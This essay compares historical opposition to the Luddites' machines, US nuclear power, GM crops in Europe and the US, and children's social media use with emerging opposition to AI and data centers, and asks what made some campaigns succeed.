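### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, some English textile workers broke machines and sent threatening letters in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. Unlike an American bookkeeper who loses her work to software today, most English textile workers in 1811 could not legally vote or join a union.

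The Luddites mostly objected to how employers used technology, although "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes technology itself. Nottinghamshire's knitters worked on stocking frames, a type of machine more than 200 years old. They were angry at employers who made shoddy stockings on wide frames, hired people without a full apprenticeship and cut rates of pay. They often left other employers' frames alone. Yorkshire's croppers, who finished woolen cloth by hand, however, opposed particular machines that could replace them. They had asked Parliament to enforce old laws against some of these machines, but Parliament repealed the laws in 1809.

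The historian Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Machine Breakers* (1952), called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot." The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Authorities in York hanged 17 men the following January. The knitters also sought a law to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected the bill. Some employers raised pay for a while, but the machines remained in use.

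Farm laborers in southern England had more success than the Luddites. In 1830, they destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, and Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines never returned on the same scale. The Luddites' defeat is therefore weak evidence that resistance to technology is futile, especially in a country where most adults can vote.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

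In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the accident, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 percentage points in Harris polls. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that the lead then fell to 1 point, recovered to 19 by August and was 12 in January 1980. Strong opposition to new plants came only in the early 1980s, according to polling analysis in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, which linked much of it to the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe.

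By October 1978, before the accident, Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, a sharp reversal from previous years. The accident hardly changed that result. As with data centers, many people who accepted nuclear power in general didn't want a plant nearby.

Opposition to nuclear power crossed political lines. In conservative Kern County, California, agricultural businesses and environmentalists campaigned together against a planned nuclear plant, and 70% of voters rejected it. In *‘We Are All Harrisburg’*, Del Pero (2015) also describes New Hampshire fishermen who joined radical environmentalists because they feared that warm water from the Seabrook plant would put them out of work.

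Opponents could use federal licensing to delay a plant. In 1971, people living near the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission had to study each reactor's environmental effects itself. Licensing stopped for 18 months. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, calculated the average time the government took to approve construction:

| When the company applied and got its permit | Average review |
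|---|---|
| Both before the ruling | 14 months |
| Applied before, permit after | 40 months |
| Both after the ruling | 33 months |

Reviews had begun to lengthen before the ruling, so it can't explain the entire increase. Objectors rarely won at hearings, but they could still delay a plant. In an earlier study that Benson describes, officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 objections to the substance of an application. Yet reviews took about 11 months longer when someone objected that a plant might not prevent or contain accidents.

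These delays may have made reactors safer. Benson found that a plant whose operating license took 10% longer later reported about 4% fewer minor safety incidents. This is a correlation, but it held after adjusting for the reactors' age and technical features.

### Whether protest or cost ended new orders

US utilities placed their last nuclear reactor orders of that era in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and later canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. An article in Reason says the antinuclear movement "effectively destroyed" civilian nuclear power, and warns that the same could happen to AI. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) instead say the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the US reactor fleet.

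Others emphasize money. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, they explain that growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to about 3% after the oil shocks of the 1970s. By 1975 utilities had 35% more generating capacity than they needed at peak demand, compared with their usual target of 15% to 20%, so they had little reason to buy another reactor. Interest rates then rose to around 20%.

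The early cancellations are good evidence against blaming the accident, but not against blaming protest, which also began before 1979. Protest and cost are hard to separate because delay costs money. If a utility has borrowed *B* at interest rate *r*, a delay of *t* years adds

$$\text{extra interest} = B \times \left((1+r)^t - 1\right)$$

In a hypothetical example, a protest that delays a project with a $1 billion loan by two years costs the developer about $103 million in interest at a 5% rate and $323 million at 15%, about three times as much.

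*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more environmentalist politics, but coal plants, which attracted less opposition at the time, did not. This suggests that opposition raised costs, although those states may have differed in other ways. Most likely, falling demand and high interest rates would have ended most orders for nuclear plants anyway, and opposition made a weak investment worse.

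Nuclear power's opponents also had help from rival industries. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports a preliminary finding that fossil fuel companies gave more to congressional candidates after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and that their donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. This can't explain why American orders stopped eight years before Chernobyl, but it may help explain why they didn't resume. The paper also estimates that the worldwide decline in nuclear construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution. The authors warn against taking the number literally, but it illustrates that stopping a technology can also do harm.

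### How long the nuclear restrictions lasted

Opponents of nuclear power had much more success against new reactors than existing ones. Nuclear power's share of US electricity rose from about 11% in 1979 to about 19%, as utilities finished reactors they had already started.

State restrictions on new nuclear plants lasted for decades. Rhode Island adopted one in 1974 and California in 1976, and twelve other states followed, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Some banned new plants outright, some required approval by legislators or voters, and some made construction wait until the federal government had a permanent site for nuclear waste. Wisconsin was the first state to repeal its restrictions, in 2016. When New Jersey ended its own in April 2026, its governor promised cheaper energy, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear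 moratorium* (2026). Eight states still had long-standing moratoria, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*.

Opinion changed along with policy. Gallup (2019) found Americans split 49% to 49% on nuclear energy. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* found 61% in favor in 2025. Rising demand for electricity, partly from AI data centers, has given politicians a new reason to support it. Local opposition has lasted longer. In March 2026, 57% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans opposed a nuclear plant in their area (Gallup, 2026).

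### Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

Genetically modified (GM) crops have genes that scientists altered in a laboratory, for example to make the plants resist insects. The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, while American farmers adopted them quickly.

European opposition to genetic modification (GM) rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain, according to *Go Mobilize*, an essay on what opponents of AI could learn from GM protests. Its author spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians, but has taken part in AI protests.

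The main trigger for public opposition to GM crops in Europe was mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic modification. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that the disease had probably spread to humans. GM crops reached Europe at about the same time, and many people no longer trusted officials who told them GM food was safe.

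Opponents then found two ways to block GM food, through supermarkets and national governments. They pressed supermarkets, and between March 1998 and spring 1999 all the major chains removed GM ingredients from their products, according to *Go Mobilize*. The chains could do this cheaply by changing suppliers, and their customers lost almost nothing because the crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies. Several national governments banned crops that the European Union had already approved, and in June 1999 five declared they would block new approvals. Some of these governments included Green parties, so campaigners had allies in office.

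The United States had no comparable food scare, and federal agencies made most of the decisions. Lynch and Vogel found in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* that American regulators cooperated with the industry and gave campaign groups little access. The American biotechnology industry was also larger, with about 1,300 companies and 153,000 employees, compared with 485 companies and 39,000 employees in the European Union, according to Lynch and Vogel's figures cited by Just Food.

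Campaigners' access to decisions seems to explain more about these disputes than a general European dislike of risk does. The United States often regulated health and environmental risks more strictly than Europe in the 1970s and 1980s (AICGS, 2013). Campaigners who had little access to GM regulators in the 1990s would have had more access to nuclear licensing 20 years earlier.

Americans also had doubts about GM foods, but their doubts led to less regulation. In 2018, the Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods. Vermont required labels on GM food from July 2016, but within a month a federal law overrode the requirement with a weaker national rule. This outcome favored the industry and is a close precedent for the fight over state AI laws.

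Europe's restrictions have outlasted the halt in approvals. Stephan's *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* explains that the World Trade Organization's 2006 ruling against Europe did not resolve the dispute. In 2018, European farmers grew GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But Europe still imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed.

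### Social media

Americans liked technology companies in 2015, but much of that goodwill had gone by 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, attributes the decline partly to social media's harms and partly to products that got worse. Politicians in both parties shared the anger. In July 2024, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

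Congress has passed a few narrower laws, including the 2025 ban on sharing intimate images without consent. In 2024, it passed a law to force the sale of TikTok's US business, mainly because it feared the Chinese government's influence over the app. Rivalry with China can therefore be an argument for regulation as well as against it. States have gone further on children's safety, but courts have blocked several of their laws on free speech grounds. State laws on chatbots could face similar challenges.

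Other countries acted faster once they chose a simple rule. In his 2024 best-seller *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed keeping children under 16 off social media. Australia's ban for under-16s took effect in December 2025. It applies to companies, which face fines of up to A$49.5 million, not to children or parents. In June 2026, Britain announced plans for its own ban, according to ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026).

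*The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) reports that by October 2026, more than 60 countries were formally considering restrictions on children's use of social media, but only seven had put bans into effect. Brazil instead requires companies to link younger teenagers' accounts to their parents', according to *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children* (Hürriyet Daily News). The European Commission has proposed a ban for children under 13 and restrictions for those under 15. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or oppose full bans.

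Bans on social media for children have been hard to enforce. In the first few months of Australia's ban, more than 80% of children under 16 still used social media accounts. Only 7% of Australian children reported using software that disguises their location. Some children elsewhere have fooled age checks by drawing on a mustache. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to comply. Australia's figure may improve, but public support for a law does not guarantee that it will work.

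### The cases compared

The table gives rough judgments. It separates countries where the same technology had different results.

| Case | How wide the opposition was | How salient it was | Where opponents could block | Trigger | What they achieved | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | A few textile districts | Very high, because jobs and pay were at stake | Almost nowhere by legal means | Pay cuts, new machines | Brief pay rises | Months |
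| Nuclear power, US | Local majority by 1978, national majority later | High near plants | Hearings, courts, states, local votes | Local plans, then Three Mile Island | Delays and state restrictions | About 40 years, now weakening |
| GM crops, Europe | Majorities in several countries | High by 1999 | Supermarkets, national governments | Mad cow disease | A halt in approvals, few crops grown | Halt of over 5 years, little grown since |
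| GM crops, US | Widespread doubts, little protest | Low | Few places | None as large | A weak labeling law | Since 2016 |
| Social media, US | Broad, in both parties | High for some parents, low in most elections | States, subject to the courts | Harm to children, leaked documents | Narrow federal laws, some state laws | Too early to say |
| Social media, Australia | Broad support for limits | High among parents | The national parliament | Parents' campaigns, Haidt's book | A ban for under-16s, widely evaded | One year so far |

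National opinion only partly explains whether opposition to a technology succeeded. American utilities stopped ordering reactors while most people still supported nuclear power, and Congress did little about social media despite years of anger in both parties. The successful campaigns could influence an institution with the power to refuse the technology, such as a licensing board, a supermarket or a national government.

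When opponents succeeded, people also gave up little by refusing the technology. American utilities already had too many power plants, and European shoppers could buy the same food made with other ingredients. But Australia's ban takes away something teenagers want, and most have found a way to keep it.

Opponents of earlier technologies did not need a disaster caused by the technology itself. European opponents of GM crops benefited from a scandal about beef, and Australia acted without any single accident prompting it. Allies with different motives may matter more. Opponents of nuclear power had help from farm businesses and fossil fuel companies that didn't share all their beliefs, and the coalition against AI is similarly mixed.

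### Where AI differs

Companies can release AI models much faster than utilities could build nuclear reactors. Even the quickest reactors of the late 1960s took about five years to build, which gave opponents time to organize and go to court. A company can release a new model before a legislature has finished debating the last one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that AI is much easier to spread, because anyone can copy a model cheaply once its developer has released it. This makes a released model harder for a court to stop than a reactor, since the court can't recall every copy.

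Data centers resemble nuclear reactors more closely than AI models do, because they occupy a fixed site and depend on officials whom neighbors can reach. The history of nuclear power is therefore a better guide to opposition to data centers than to the regulation of models. Like the nuclear protesters, opponents of data centers could stop new construction while existing ones keep operating.

Another difference is that Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, uses a chatbot most working days, while few European shoppers noticed any benefit from GM soy. A law that took away her chatbot would probably meet much more resistance than one that removed an ingredient from her food. But *Go Mobilize* points out that limits on training future models would let people keep the ones they already use. Such limits might be easier to defend than a ban on current products.

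AI also has military uses, which GM crops and social media mostly don't. Nuclear technology has them too, but American protesters could challenge a power plant at a local hearing without affecting the weapons program. The same AI model may be used to write letters and to help plan a military operation, so it is harder to restrict one use without affecting the other. But rivalry with other countries didn't save the nuclear industry. In the late 1970s, a Republican congressman accused President Jimmy Carter of accepting an "Atomic Sputnik," meaning that the Soviet Union was getting ahead, yet orders for new plants didn't come.

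The largest AI companies are much richer than the seed companies were. In 2023, *Go Mobilize* judged that the AI lobby was probably still no larger than the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s, but that is now out of date. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2003, and lobbying firms earned nearly as much from AI-related work in 2025 alone. A reader's comment on *Efficacy of AI Activism* warns that AI companies could spend tens of billions, and compares AI to railroads rather than GM crops. But the essay's main reason for pessimism, a lack of political allies, is also out of date, because governors and members of Congress in both parties now support restrictions.

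Europe's experience with different national rules may not apply to the United States either. Strict countries in Europe could block a looser common rule, so companies came to support stricter standards across Europe to get a single market. In the United States, AI companies can ask Congress to override the strict states, as the food industry did with Vermont's labeling law.

### How little four cases can prove

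Six yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a trigger occurred or whether opponents could block a project, can combine in 64 ways. Four technologies, even when split by country, cover only a few of these combinations. Almost any explanation could fit so few cases, including the one offered here about access to decisions and what people lose by refusing.

The cases are also famous, partly because of how they ended. Technologies that most people disliked for a few years and then accepted rarely get their own histories, and leaving them out makes opposition look more powerful than it is. Counting only dramatic bans understates its power, because it misses products that companies quietly changed or never launched.

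The cases aren't independent of each other. Anger at social media companies has carried over to AI, and campaigners learn from earlier fights. Historians disagree about what caused the outcomes, especially for nuclear power, so a lesson drawn from one case may rest on a mistaken account of it. A better study would start with every technology that most people opposed in polls at some point, then record what happened to each over the next 20 years.
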